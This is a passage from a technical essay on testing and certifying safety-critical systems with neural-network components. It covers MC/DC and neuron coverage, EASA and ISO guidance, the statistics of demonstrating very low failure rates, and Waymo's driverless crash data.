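The requirements that matter most for safety are usually percentages, which are harder to combine. If the detector breaks its guarantee in at most 1% of encounters with pedestrians, and the tracker breaks its own in at most 1%, then at least one guarantee fails in at most 2% of encounters, even if the components' mistakes are related. But the tracker's 1% must come from tests on this detector's actual output. After the detector is retrained, that figure no longer applies, because the detector's mistakes may be rarer but of a kind that the tracker handles badly. A tracker contract that held for every permitted input would still apply after the retraining.

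Contracts can still make the problem much smaller. In the braking example, engineers can analyse the planner and brakes in the ordinary way, leaving two requirements for the detector. Each distance it reports must be within 2 metres of the truth, which engineers can check against a laser measurement. It must also report every pedestrian in the car's path. This second requirement is easy to understand, but it covers every image in which a pedestrian could appear, and nobody knows how to define that set of images in terms of pixels.

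## Opaque internals and the loss of structural coverage

Even if engineers could define exactly which images contain a pedestrian, they would still have to test the camera detector on a sample of them, because nobody can tell from its weights (its trained parameters) how it will handle the rest. With ordinary software, testers can read the code to find which cases they have not yet tried, and aviation's rules for its most critical programs depend on this. According to the second half of premise 4, testers lose that help with learned components. This is largely true of neural networks, though "black box" is a loose name for the problem.

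### Three meanings of "black box"

In *black-box testing*, the tester works only from inputs and outputs, even if the code is available, as when someone tests a calculator app by typing in sums. People also call a model a black box when its vendor withholds the weights, as with a language model that customers can query but not inspect. A third use of the term is for models whose weights are open but that nobody understands, as with many models that anyone can download.

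A tester who has ignored the code can start reading it, and a customer can negotiate for withheld weights, but obtaining the weights does not make them intelligible. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) reports that commercial secrecy had already turned several otherwise transparent US military systems into black boxes for their testers. It recommends that the Department of Defense obtain rights to the decision-making software. With the weights, a tester can at least calculate which pixels most affected an output, or search for small changes that would reverse it.

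Opacity is also different from a missing specification. If a vendor sells a routine that sorts a list of numbers but refuses to show how it works, customers can still check any result by confirming that the numbers are in order and that none has been added or lost. They can do this every time the routine runs and reject a bad result before anything uses it.

Suppose someone writes a pedestrian detector as one readable rule: a pedestrian is an upright object between 0.5 and 2.2 metres tall that moves at less than 3 metres a second. Anyone can see what this program will do, but reading the rule doesn't show whether it is right to exclude a jogger, a person lying in the road or a child on a scooter. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, suggest that recognising a pedestrian may be impossible to specify completely, because people learn such categories partly from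 examples. They treat the opacity of neural networks as a separate obstacle. The camera detector has both problems, and solving one would not solve the other.

### What readable code gives a tester

The tracker in the braking chain deletes any object it has not received for 0.25 seconds. A tester who reads this rule in the code knows to try gaps of 0.24 and 0.26 seconds. If no other code uses the length of the gap, the tester also knows that the tracker will treat gaps of 0.1 and 0.2 seconds alike, so one test can cover both.

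Code can also reveal behaviour that nobody asked for, such as a shortcut a programmer left in to skip the radar during laboratory tests. No requirement covers the shortcut, so no test based on the requirements would check for it, but someone reading the code may notice it. After a failure, engineers can use the code to work out which other inputs will fail for the same reason.

Porter and colleagues write that black-box systems prevent testers from making inferences about untested scenarios. This is slightly too strong, because testers can use a random sample to estimate statistically how the system will behave on other inputs drawn in the same way. But they cannot tell from the sample which untested scenario the system will handle differently from the rest.

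*Structural coverage* turns some of this reading into a measurement. The weakest common version, statement coverage, is the share of the program's statements that have run during testing. Decision coverage also requires each decision to have evaluated to both true and false. Neither measure shows that the results were correct, which the oracle must still check.

### Modified condition/decision coverage

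Aviation's strictest form of structural coverage is *modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC. A condition is a single true-or-false expression, and a decision is the whole expression built from conditions. The tests must make every condition and every decision both true and false, and must show that each condition can change its decision's outcome by itself.

Suppose that a simple emergency brake operates when an object is in the car's lane and is either closing fast or very near. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

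| Test | In lane | Closing fast | Very near | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the object is in the lane, tests 1 and 3 only in closing speed, and tests 3 and 4 only in nearness. The decision changes within each pair. A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 such tests, while testing every combination takes 2^n. Ten conditions may therefore need only 11 tests instead of 1,024.

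These four tests would expose many mistakes, such as an "and" typed as an "or", but not all of them. If the programmer wrote "either closing fast or very near, but not both", the program would pass all four tests and then fail to brake for an object that was both.

DO-178C, the guidance that regulators accept for aircraft software, requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for software whose failure could be catastrophic. It requires decision coverage at the next level down and statement coverage at the level below that. Engineers write tests from the requirements, then measure coverage. If the tests never ran part of the code, engineers have to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

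*Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* (Kuhn, 2023) puts testing and verification at 88% of the cost of developing life-critical aviation software, compared with about half for consumer software.

### Full coverage from two tests

A neural network runs on ordinary code, mostly a loop that multiplies and adds numbers. The same lines run for a pedestrian, a lamp post or a blank image. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) states that data determine the behaviour of a learned component, while instructions determine that of a classical program. A test with one image can therefore execute nearly every line but give little evidence of how the network will handle the next image.

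A closer analogy treats each neuron as a decision. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and, in a common design, outputs the total if it is positive ("on") and zero otherwise ("off"). Since this decision has only one condition, MC/DC just requires each neuron to be on in one test and off in another.

A network with three neurons is enough to show how little that can mean. Its input x is the brightness of the scene, from 0 to 10, and its output is a correction in metres to the distance of a pedestrian. The correct answer is always zero. After training, the neurons are:

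- a = max(0, x − 4)
- b = max(0, x − 5)
- c = max(0, x − 6)

The output is 10 × (a − 2b + c). At a brightness of 0, all three neurons are off and the output is zero. At 10, all three are on, with values of 6, 5 and 4, and the output is 10 × (6 − 10 + 4), which is also zero. These two tests turn every neuron both on and off, and both pass. But at a brightness of 5, only the first neuron is on, and the network shifts the pedestrian's reported position by 10 metres.

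Testing every pattern of on and off neurons would have found this error, since only four patterns can occur here and one of them appears only where the network is wrong. Such testing is impractical for larger networks. A thousand neurons have 2^1000 conceivable patterns, or about 10^301, and although many can never occur, those that can are usually far too many to test.

### The rise and fall of neuron coverage

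In *DeepXplore* (2017), Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates above a chosen threshold. They gave ten random inputs to each of a range of networks, including ones for steering cars and detecting malicious files. The inputs executed all the code in every network but never activated more than 34% of the neurons. Neuron coverage therefore at least showed that the testing was incomplete, which code coverage did not.

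DeepXplore then searched for inputs that raised coverage and made similar networks disagree, and found thousands of wrong outputs. Lei Ma and colleagues refined the measure in *DeepGauge* (2018) by dividing each neuron's range of values into many sections and counting how many the tests reached. Youcheng Sun and colleagues came closer to MC/DC in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) by checking whether a change in one neuron could switch another in the next layer while the other neurons in the first one's layer kept their signs.

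Neuron coverage would be useful if test sets with higher coverage found more defects. Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020) by modifying programs that generate misleading inputs so that the inputs would also activate a wider variety of neurons. The resulting test sets had higher coverage but found fewer defects, contained less natural images and produced outputs biased towards particular classes.

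In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Zenan Li and colleagues had already suggested why the early results looked so good. They found misleading inputs throughout the finely divided space that coverage measures define. A program that searches for such inputs will therefore find some whether or not it raises coverage, so the early results were probably due to the search rather than to higher coverage.

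Activating more neurons may still be useful for some purposes, despite these experiments. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a review of 89 papers, describes another use, choosing the inputs most worth paying people to label. But it lists the relation between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem. A certifier needs to know that relation before accepting a coverage percentage as evidence of safety.

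### Why a pass does not extend to the next image

A trained network that has stopped learning normally gives the same output for identical inputs. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) notes that its correct and incorrect answers are repeatable in this sense. But on the road, a camera almost never records exactly the same image twice, so passing a test on one image is useful only if the result extends to similar images.

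Ordinary programs can also change their behaviour abruptly, as the tracker does at a quarter of a second, but a tester can read in the code where the change occurs. In a network, thousands or millions of weights together determine the boundary between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", and this boundary can pass very close to an image that the network classifies correctly.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) gives part of the reason. Suppose a neuron multiplies each of a million pixels by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. Someone brightens every pixel with a positive weight by a thousandth of the full range and darkens the rest by the same amount. Each change raises the total by only 0.00001, but together the million changes raise it by 10. If the pixels to brighten and darken were chosen at random, most of the effect would cancel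 and the total would typically change by about 0.01.

A tester who tried only random noise would conclude that the neuron's output was stable, although an input change of the same size in another direction shifts that output a thousand times as much. A person would notice neither change. NIST gives the example of an altered stop sign that a network classifies as a speed limit sign.

Natural changes to an input are not chosen to be in the worst direction, so worst-case inputs matter more for security than for the everyday failure rate. But natural changes are not random noise either. A low sun or a dirty windscreen alters many pixels together, and the tester cannot tell in advance which of these changes will change the neuron's output.

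Errors that repeat from one image to the next also affect how good a detector needs to be. Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. The safety assessment allows its learned component to fail in 2 of every 10,000 flights, and the component receives 12 images in which to confirm a sign. If one detection were enough for a warning and the misses were independent, the detector could miss 49% of images and stay within a limit of 2 in 10,000. If a sign missed in one image is missed in all 12, the detector can miss only 0.02% of images. The real requirement lies between these extremes and also depends on how many detections the system needs before it warns the pilot.

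### What certifiers ask for instead

Standards written for ordinary code apply only partly to learned components. Salay and colleagues reviewed the 34 techniques that ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, listed for individual software units. About 40% of them, such as a rule against using one variable name for several things, had no meaning for a learned component. Others, such as testing boundary values, applied unchanged because they do not depend on the component's internals.

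The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published detailed guidance for learned components in March 2024, as Issue 02 of its AI concept paper. The developer first describes the conditions in which the component will operate, such as the permitted ranges of light and weather, and then has to show that the data and tests cover them. The coverage requirement therefore applies to the component's operating conditions rather than its code.

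EASA expects developers to use separate data sets for training, for adjusting the model during development and for the final test. Developers have to check that each set is complete and representative. One method EASA suggests is to divide the operating conditions into boxes and count the examples in each. The ten driving conditions counted earlier, with four settings each, would need over a million boxes, so a set of 100,000 images would leave at least 90% of them empty. EASA acknowledges that judging completeness usually takes extensive expert work.

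A large data set can still be incomplete. Kuhn describes models trained to spot aircraft in satellite images, one using 21,151 images from southern California and the other 10,849 from northern California. The model trained on the southern images did worse on the northern ones, but the model trained on the smaller northern set did not do worse on the southern ones. About 12% of the pairs of feature values in the northern images never occurred in the southern ones, while only 2% of the pairs in the southern images were missing from the northern ones. This is one example, and Kuhn says the link between such gaps and accuracy needs much more study.

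EASA asks developers for evidence that they can reproduce the training process. They also have to analyse how the result changes if they replace some of the data, introduce labelling errors or start from different random weights.

The tests include sensor noise, rare conditions such as fog, inputs from outside the intended conditions and inputs designed to mislead the model. They have to cover all pairs of operating parameters. Developers then repeat many of these tests on the hardware that will fly, and test the component with representative connections to its sensors and the rest of the system. Testing with these connections matters most for interaction faults. If poor results lead developers to change the data or the training, they may need a new test set, because the old one is no longer independent of the model.

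EASA requires a final check that all this work is complete, to support confidence that the model has no unintended behaviour. This check replaces structural coverage, which serves much the same purpose under DO-178C. A coverage tool can identify a line of code that never ran, but no tool can identify an operating condition that nobody thought to list.

Structural coverage still applies in aircraft that use trained models. EASA expects developers to follow the usual software guidance when they turn the trained model into a program, and the planner and brake controller in a braking chain would need full structural coverage. For a model bought from a vendor, EASA allows the developer to rely on the vendor's documents for much of the evidence about training. If those documents are inadequate, the developer has to supply the evidence, which would be difficult without the vendor's data and weights.

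All this is still guidance. In November 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI, which it describes as a response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026 it released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) says adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and more advanced automation. Comments closed in August. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

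The aviation industry's own standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is also unfinished. EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards, is preparing it with the US-based SAE International. In August 2025 they were aiming to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and supporting documents are due in June 2027.

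Car makers already have ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. It is a "publicly available specification", a step short of a full international standard, and it supplements ISO 26262. Developers use it to build an *assurance argument*, a structured case that links each safety claim to its evidence.

| Document | Data | Training | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Separate sets, checked against the operating conditions | Reproducible process; analysis of its sensitivity to changes | Unseen data, all pairs of parameters, adverse and misleading inputs, final hardware |
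| ED-324/ARP6983 (draft) | Sets checked against written data requirements | Documented steps from requirements to a fixed model | Tests of the trained model, then of the software or hardware that runs it |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Analysis of gaps and labelling errors throughout the data's life | Justified choice of model and development measures | Tests against safety requirements, followed by monitoring in use |

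All three share the weakness that a developer still has to decide how good the results must be. Pai points out that current aviation guidance does not explain how to turn a safety target for the aircraft into a performance requirement for the model. Engineers avoid this question for ordinary software because DO-178C sets the rigour of the process and no failure probability, but a detector that is expected to make some errors needs a numerical requirement.

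### Reading the neurons

Researchers in *interpretability*, the study of how trained networks work inside, reply that the opacity may be temporary. Researchers had widely believed that a typical neuron mixes several unrelated concepts, so inspecting neurons individually would be nearly useless. Nick Cammarata argued in October 2026 that individual neurons are more understandable than this belief implies, and researchers at Anthropic argued the same in November.

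If they are right, the third sense of "black box" is less secure than most of the testing literature assumes. Even so, testers might still be unable to generalise from one input to another. In the three-neuron network above, each neuron measures only how far the brightness exceeds a fixed level. The 10-metre error comes from the way the output combines these measurements. It is an interaction fault inside a single component, so descriptions of the individual neurons would not reveal it.

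Unexplained neurons matter too. Suppose a decision depends on 20 neurons, and each has a 90% chance of being understood, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are understood is 0.9^20, or about 12%. An engineer might not need to understand all of them, but would have to show that the unexplained ones could not reverse the decision.

A description also has to hold for inputs that nobody used to produce it. Kuhn demonstrates a method that derives readable rules from a classifier's inputs and outputs. In one database, every animal that laid eggs, had four legs and did not live in water was a reptile. That rule is easy to understand and correct for the whole database, but it would classify the echidna, a mammal, as a reptile. The label "pedestrian's legs", given to a neuron after someone has looked at a few hundred images, could also be wrong for other images.

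Porter and colleagues propose testing explanations of how a system makes decisions. For example, if researchers conclude that the camera detector relies heavily on the gap between a pedestrian's legs, they should predict, before running any tests, that it will miss more people in long coats. If it does, they have found a dangerous weakness that a random sample might not have revealed, and if it doesn't, their explanation is wrong or incomplete. Testers can already use findings about neurons in this way without explaining the whole network.

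A test of one path through a program can stand for other inputs that take that path because the code shows that they receive the same treatment. To replace structural coverage, researchers would need to sort images into groups that the detector demonstrably treats alike, and show that the groups cover everything the camera might capture. Testers could then count the groups they had tested. They might have to start again after each update. Salay and colleagues warn that retraining on slightly different data can rearrange a network's internal structure arbitrarily, even if its behaviour hardly changes.

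## How much testing a very low failure rate requires

If nobody can tell from a detector's internals which images it treats alike, engineers could instead run the whole system for long enough and count the failures. Premise 5, that safety-critical targets are too low for this to work, is right for the strictest targets, such as the one failure in a billion flight hours that aircraft designers aim for in flight controls. It is only partly right for cars, because driverless taxis have now covered enough miles to answer some questions about injuries.

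### What a run without failures establishes

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent of one another. The chance that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. After a clean run, testers want to know how large p could still be. At 95% confidence, they take the value of p that would have given a clean run only 5% of the time:

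e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and p is below about 3/n.

After 3,000 trips without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 trips. For 99% confidence, the multiplier rises from 3 to 4.6, so the same claim requires about 4,600 failure-free trials (Littlewood, 2000, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*).

The same formula works for hours of operation. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours requires about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years. If one failure occurs during testing, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

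The test can also reject systems that meet the target. A system that averages one failure per billion hours just meets it, but has only a 5% chance of running for 3 billion hours without failing. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system would need a failure rate about 28 times lower than the target.

### Ten billion hours

The classic statement of premise 5 dates from 1993 and comes from two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. This is ten times stricter than one failure in a billion hours, because it allows one failure in every 10 billion hours on average. They calculated how long testers would have to wait, on average, to see a single failure:

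| Copies on test | Average wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even these figures understate the testing needed, because one failure gives only a very rough estimate of a rate, and a test with no failures would have to run three times as long to give 95% confidence. Butler and Finelli thought that the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies.

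Testing is much more practical for systems that act rarely. A flight-control computer processes ten or more inputs a second, and each is another chance to fail. A nuclear reactor's protection system has to act only when something goes wrong, so its target is a probability of failure per demand, meaning each time it is called on to act. Testers can simulate these demands one after another without waiting for real emergencies. Supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands takes about 46,000 demands without a failure, and Littlewood reports that the software protecting the Sizewell B power station in England went through a test on that scale.

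Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can sometimes put a useful number on software reliability, and that engineers who only follow a standard may then miss chances to reduce risk. To claim a failure rate of at most one in a million with 99% confidence, they need 4.61 million tests, all passed. Ashmore's team had tested a control algorithm at 320 cases a second on each processor core, and at that speed a 32-core computer would finish in under eight minutes. Most of the testing time was spent running the oracle, a formal specification that a computer could execute, which is not available for a camera detector.

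Ashmore also explains why a modest failure probability for software is better than none. Suppose a hazard occurs if the software and its mechanical backup both fail, or if some other part fails. The backup fails with probability 1 in 100 and the other part with probability 1 in 100,000. Analysts sometimes enter an absurdly small figure for the software, such as 10^−31, which makes the other part look like the main danger. If the evidence supports only 1 in 100 for the software, the software and its backup fail together with probability 1 in 10,000. That is ten times as likely as the other part failing, so engineers who concentrated on the other part were improving the wrong one.

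But Ashmore concedes that failure targets set per hour are harder to test. Showing that a system fails no more than once in a million hours would take 4.61 million hours of testing, which he describes as stretching plausibility, and the aviation target is a thousand times stricter.

### Extrapolating from bugs already fixed

Developers test a program, fix the bugs they find and test again, and the program usually becomes more reliable as they go. A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to this history and extends it, so that developers can estimate the reliability of the latest version without testing it from scratch.

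Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs at the first measurement, and on 0.08% after five fixes. On the fitted curve, each fix cut the failure probability to about a quarter of its previous value. At ten inputs a second, their target allows a failure probability of 2.8 × 10^−15 per input, which the curve reaches after 23 fixes. But developers would have to find the 23rd bug before they could fix it, and by then the program would fail so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

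Littlewood found the same diminishing returns in the records of a real command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent bugs are found early, so the remaining ones are harder to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less. In a 1984 study of IBM products, about a third of each product's known faults were so rare that any one of them would appear about once in 5,000 years of operation. Interaction faults that need several unusual conditions at once plausibly belong to this group, though the IBM figures do not identify them.

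A more serious objection, even for modest targets, is that the last fix might have introduced a new fault, which the program's earlier history cannot rule out. Littlewood's cautious answer is to treat the program as new after any fix and count only the failure-free operation since then.

### Voting among several versions

If three computers vote, one can fail without harm. Engineers have long used this to protect against worn-out hardware, and the arithmetic seems to work just as well for software. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, and each version fails on one input in a million. If the failures are independent, the probability that two versions fail on the same input is about 3 × 10^−12. A failure rate of one in a million is easy to test for in each version, and it seems to support a far stronger claim about the system.

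In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that versions of a program fail independently by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli report that the experiment rejected independence at the 99% level and that other researchers confirmed the finding.

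Programmers tend to make similar mistakes, but Littlewood points out that even without this, versions would fail together more often than independence predicts, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each version independently fails on 7% of these, and that no version ever fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.07% of all inputs, as in the experiment. If failures were independent across all inputs, a given pair would fail together on 0.00005% of them. The pair actually fails together on 1% × 7% × 7%, or 0.0049%, which is 100 times higher. A pedestrian in dark clothes at night, for example, is a hard input for any camera-based detector, whoever trained it.

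Experiments agree, as Littlewood says, that several versions are still usually better than one, but nobody knows how much better in a given case. Measuring the improvement leads back to the original problem. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. Someone could test them for 100 years, probably without seeing a joint failure, then assume independence and claim a joint failure rate hundreds of times lower than the true one. So although an experiment can reveal dependence in unreliable software, it cannot establish independence in software that almost never fails.

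Aircraft software is in use even though the guidance for it sets no failure probability. Littlewood notes that the drafters of the 1992 edition did not trust any method of estimating one. He sees no evidence that good practice alone guarantees a billion hours between failures. But a system can be extremely reliable even if no one can prove it in advance, and Littlewood accepts that the service records of recent airliners had borne out engineers' earlier claims about them.

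### Why the number of interfaces drops out

The formula 3/n contains no term for the number of components or interfaces. If testers draw 3,000 trips at random from those the car will really make, and none ends in a failure, they can be 95% confident that the car fails on fewer than one trip in 1,000. This holds whether the remaining failures involve one component or six, and whether or not anyone had thought of the combination. Similarly, a poll of 1,000 voters is about as informative in a large country as in a small one.

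Testers can bound the total failure rate statistically despite the braking chain's 57 groups of components or the million combinations of driving conditions, provided the target is loose enough for the testing to be practical and the trials resemble future use. This qualifies the argument so far. Such complexity makes it hard to find the faults, explain them and show that none exist, but a statistical bound doesn't require any of these.

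This second condition usually fails because of the *operational profile*, the probability distribution of inputs in use. Suppose one trip in 1,000 is in fog, and a car completes 3 million trips without a failure. Overall, it fails on fewer than one trip in a million. But only 3,000 of the trips were in fog, so the failure rate in fog could be as high as one in 1,000. If the company now moves the same car to a city where half of all trips are foggy, it can claim only that the car fails there on fewer than one trip in 2,000, a bound 500 times weaker.

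Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, found such a gap in a real detector. It recognised 65% of the more than 24,000 people labelled in a set of driving images, but only 5 out of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Many of the labelled people may be small or far away, so neither figure shows how likely the detector is to miss someone in front of the car. The overall percentage looks precise because the sample is large, but it gives almost no information about how the detector performs in fog.

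A retrained detector is a new component, so under Littlewood's cautious rule the count of clean trials goes back to zero. That may be too strict, since a good record is also evidence about the company that trained the model. But a retrained model can be better on average and still disrupt components that had adapted to its old mistakes, so the miles driven with the old model cannot simply be counted toward the new one.

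### Starting from what engineers already know

The 3/n bound ignores anything known about the system before the test. Engineers usually know a good deal from reviewing the design, analysing the code and seeing how similar systems performed. Bayesian methods express this knowledge as a *prior*, a probability for each possible failure rate before testing, and then update it with the test results.

A prior with very little information hardly helps. If every failure rate is initially equally likely, then after T hours without failure the chance of surviving another t hours is T/(T + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has only an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, as Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini pointed out in 1993.

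A stronger prior can greatly reduce the testing required. Suppose engineers are 99% sure before testing that a program contains no fault that matters, and that a faulty program would fail r times an hour. The probability that the program is faulty and still survives T hours is about 0.01 × e^(−rT), so the fault adds about 0.01 × r × e^(−rT) to the expected failure rate. This addition is small when r is large, because the test would almost certainly have exposed the fault, and when r is tiny, because failures would be rare. It is greatest at r = 1/T, where the expected rate is about 0.0037/T. To bring this down to one failure per billion hours, the engineers need 3.7 million hours without a failure instead of 3 billion, which a thousand copies running in parallel could complete in five months.

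The reduction in test hours comes almost entirely from the engineers' 99% prior confidence. If they are only 90% sure, they need about 40 million hours. Someone has to justify the 99%, and a test of a few million hours is not enough to do so. Littlewood, Strigini and others have since developed conservative versions of this reasoning, which use only the claims about the prior that engineers are willing to defend and assume the worst about everything else. Xingyu Zhao, Strigini and colleagues applied the approach to road tests of autonomous vehicles in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

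At Sizewell, the evidence included tests and an unusually large analysis of the code. Experts weighed it informally and agreed that it justified a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, but not the one in 10,000 originally required. A re-examination of the whole plant then showed that one in 1,000 was good enough. The plant also has a much simpler backup system with no software. Littlewood suggests that engineers could combine a failure rate for a complex main system with the probability that its simple backup is perfect. If the main system fails once in 10,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that the backup has any fault, both fail at most once in a million demands. This assumes that the main system is no more likely to fail when the backup is imperfect, which is easier to believe than that two complex programs fail independently.

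A high probability of perfection might be defensible for the planner or the brake controller, but the idea is hard to apply to a camera detector, because its developers expect it to make mistakes. Bayesian methods can still show where the evidence about the detector is thin. Herd and colleagues keep a separate estimate for each combination of weather and light. When they switched from a pessimistic prior to an optimistic one, the estimate for clear days moved by less than 0.1 percentage points, while the estimate for fog at dawn or dusk rose from 22% to 28% because it was based on only 22 examples.

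### Simulating the rare cases on purpose

Most miles are uneventful, so most of a road test is wasted. In a simulator, testers can make dangerous events more common and correct for the added frequency afterwards, a technique called *importance sampling*. Suppose another driver cuts in sharply on one trip in a million. The simulator makes this happen on one trip in ten, which is 100,000 times as often, so each resulting crash counts as 1/100,000 of a crash. If the car crashes in 5 out of 1,000 simulated trips, its estimated crash rate from sharp cut-ins is 5 in 100 million trips. At that rate, testers on real roads would need 20 million trips, on average, to see one such crash.

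In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Shuo Feng and colleagues trained a program to choose when simulated drivers should behave dangerously. They tested a real car on physical tracks amid simulated traffic and reported evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving. A speed-up of 100,000 would reduce 342,000 years of testing to about 3.4 years.

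The corrected figure depends on the testers' assumptions about how common each situation is. If sharp cut-ins are ten times as common as the testers believe, the estimate is ten times too low. The program that searches for dangerous situations may also rarely try the one that causes most of the crashes. A long simulation may then miss that situation altogether and produce a low estimate with a misleadingly small margin of error.

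A simulator also misses any interaction that its builders did not model. If it has no model of the car's suspension, for example, it will never reproduce the camera's nodding in the braking chain, however many trips it runs. Engineers can check a simulator against common events such as near misses and minor collisions, but not directly against failures that happen once in a billion hours, because they have almost no real cases to compare it with.

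Simulation is more reliable for crashes that have already happened. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own system. In the simulations, the system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results show that the system avoids many fatal human mistakes, but they cannot reveal deaths that only a driverless car would cause, because records of human drivers' crashes do not include them.

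### What driverless miles can settle

Driving is the best public test of premise 5, because human drivers set a much less strict target than aviation does. In 2016 the research organisation RAND put the American road death rate at about 1.09 per 100 million miles, or roughly one death in 3 million hours at 30 miles an hour. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports RAND's conclusion that a company would need 275 million miles (3 divided by the death rate) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars were at least this safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. People often cited the estimate as a reason test driving could never be enough.

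Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance RAND calculated. The company compares its crashes with those an average human driver would have over the same distance in the same parts of the same cities. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences.

| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
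|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 440 | About 80 | 82% |
| A pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. Waymo's count of serious-injury crashes is small, but a fleet with three such crashes could plausibly have had a true average of up to about nine, which is still far below 58. The data are therefore sufficient to conclude that the cars have been involved in fewer injury crashes than human drivers on these streets.

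Waymo does not report deaths separately from serious injuries because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. At RAND's rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over this distance. A fleet with one death would look much safer, but average drivers would have one or none about a fifth of the time. The same difficulty affects serious injuries in a single city. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta. Human drivers would have about two on average over that distance, but they would have none about 15% of the time.

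Smaller fleets provide even less evidence about injury rates. According to The Straits Times' *30 self-driving vehicles logged nearly 190,000km on S'pore roads* (2026), Singapore's driverless vehicles covered 189,300 kilometres in nine months without injuring anyone. By the 3/n rule, this shows that they cause fewer than one injury crash per 63,000 kilometres. The human drivers in Waymo's comparison have about one per 430,000 kilometres, so a fleet with almost seven times their injury-crash rate could also have driven that distance without injuring anyone.

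Waymo did most of the analysis of its crashes itself, although it uses public crash reports and other researchers can check the work. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, separately studied about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, than for human drivers. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

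Critics object to the comparison with average drivers because some of those drivers are drunk or in old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics think the results mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Newer cars do have fewer insurance claims, but Waymo cites a study of 25 million miles in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, so better equipment probably explains only a small part of the difference. Infobae also quotes the safety engineer Phil Koopman, who says that overall figures can make unusual cases and minor incidents seem less important.

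Events in autumn 2026 supported Koopman's point. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because the company has driven too few freeway miles, but by then it was also selling freeway trips. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes eleven incidents between 1 October and 9 November in which Waymo cars entered or mishandled closed lanes. California called the freeway service an imminent hazard and stopped it, and Waymo suspended freeway trips and recalled all 4,488 cars. Nobody was hurt, so these incidents would not have appeared in the injury figures. Hundreds of millions of miles on city streets had provided very little evidence of how the cars would handle roadworks on a freeway.

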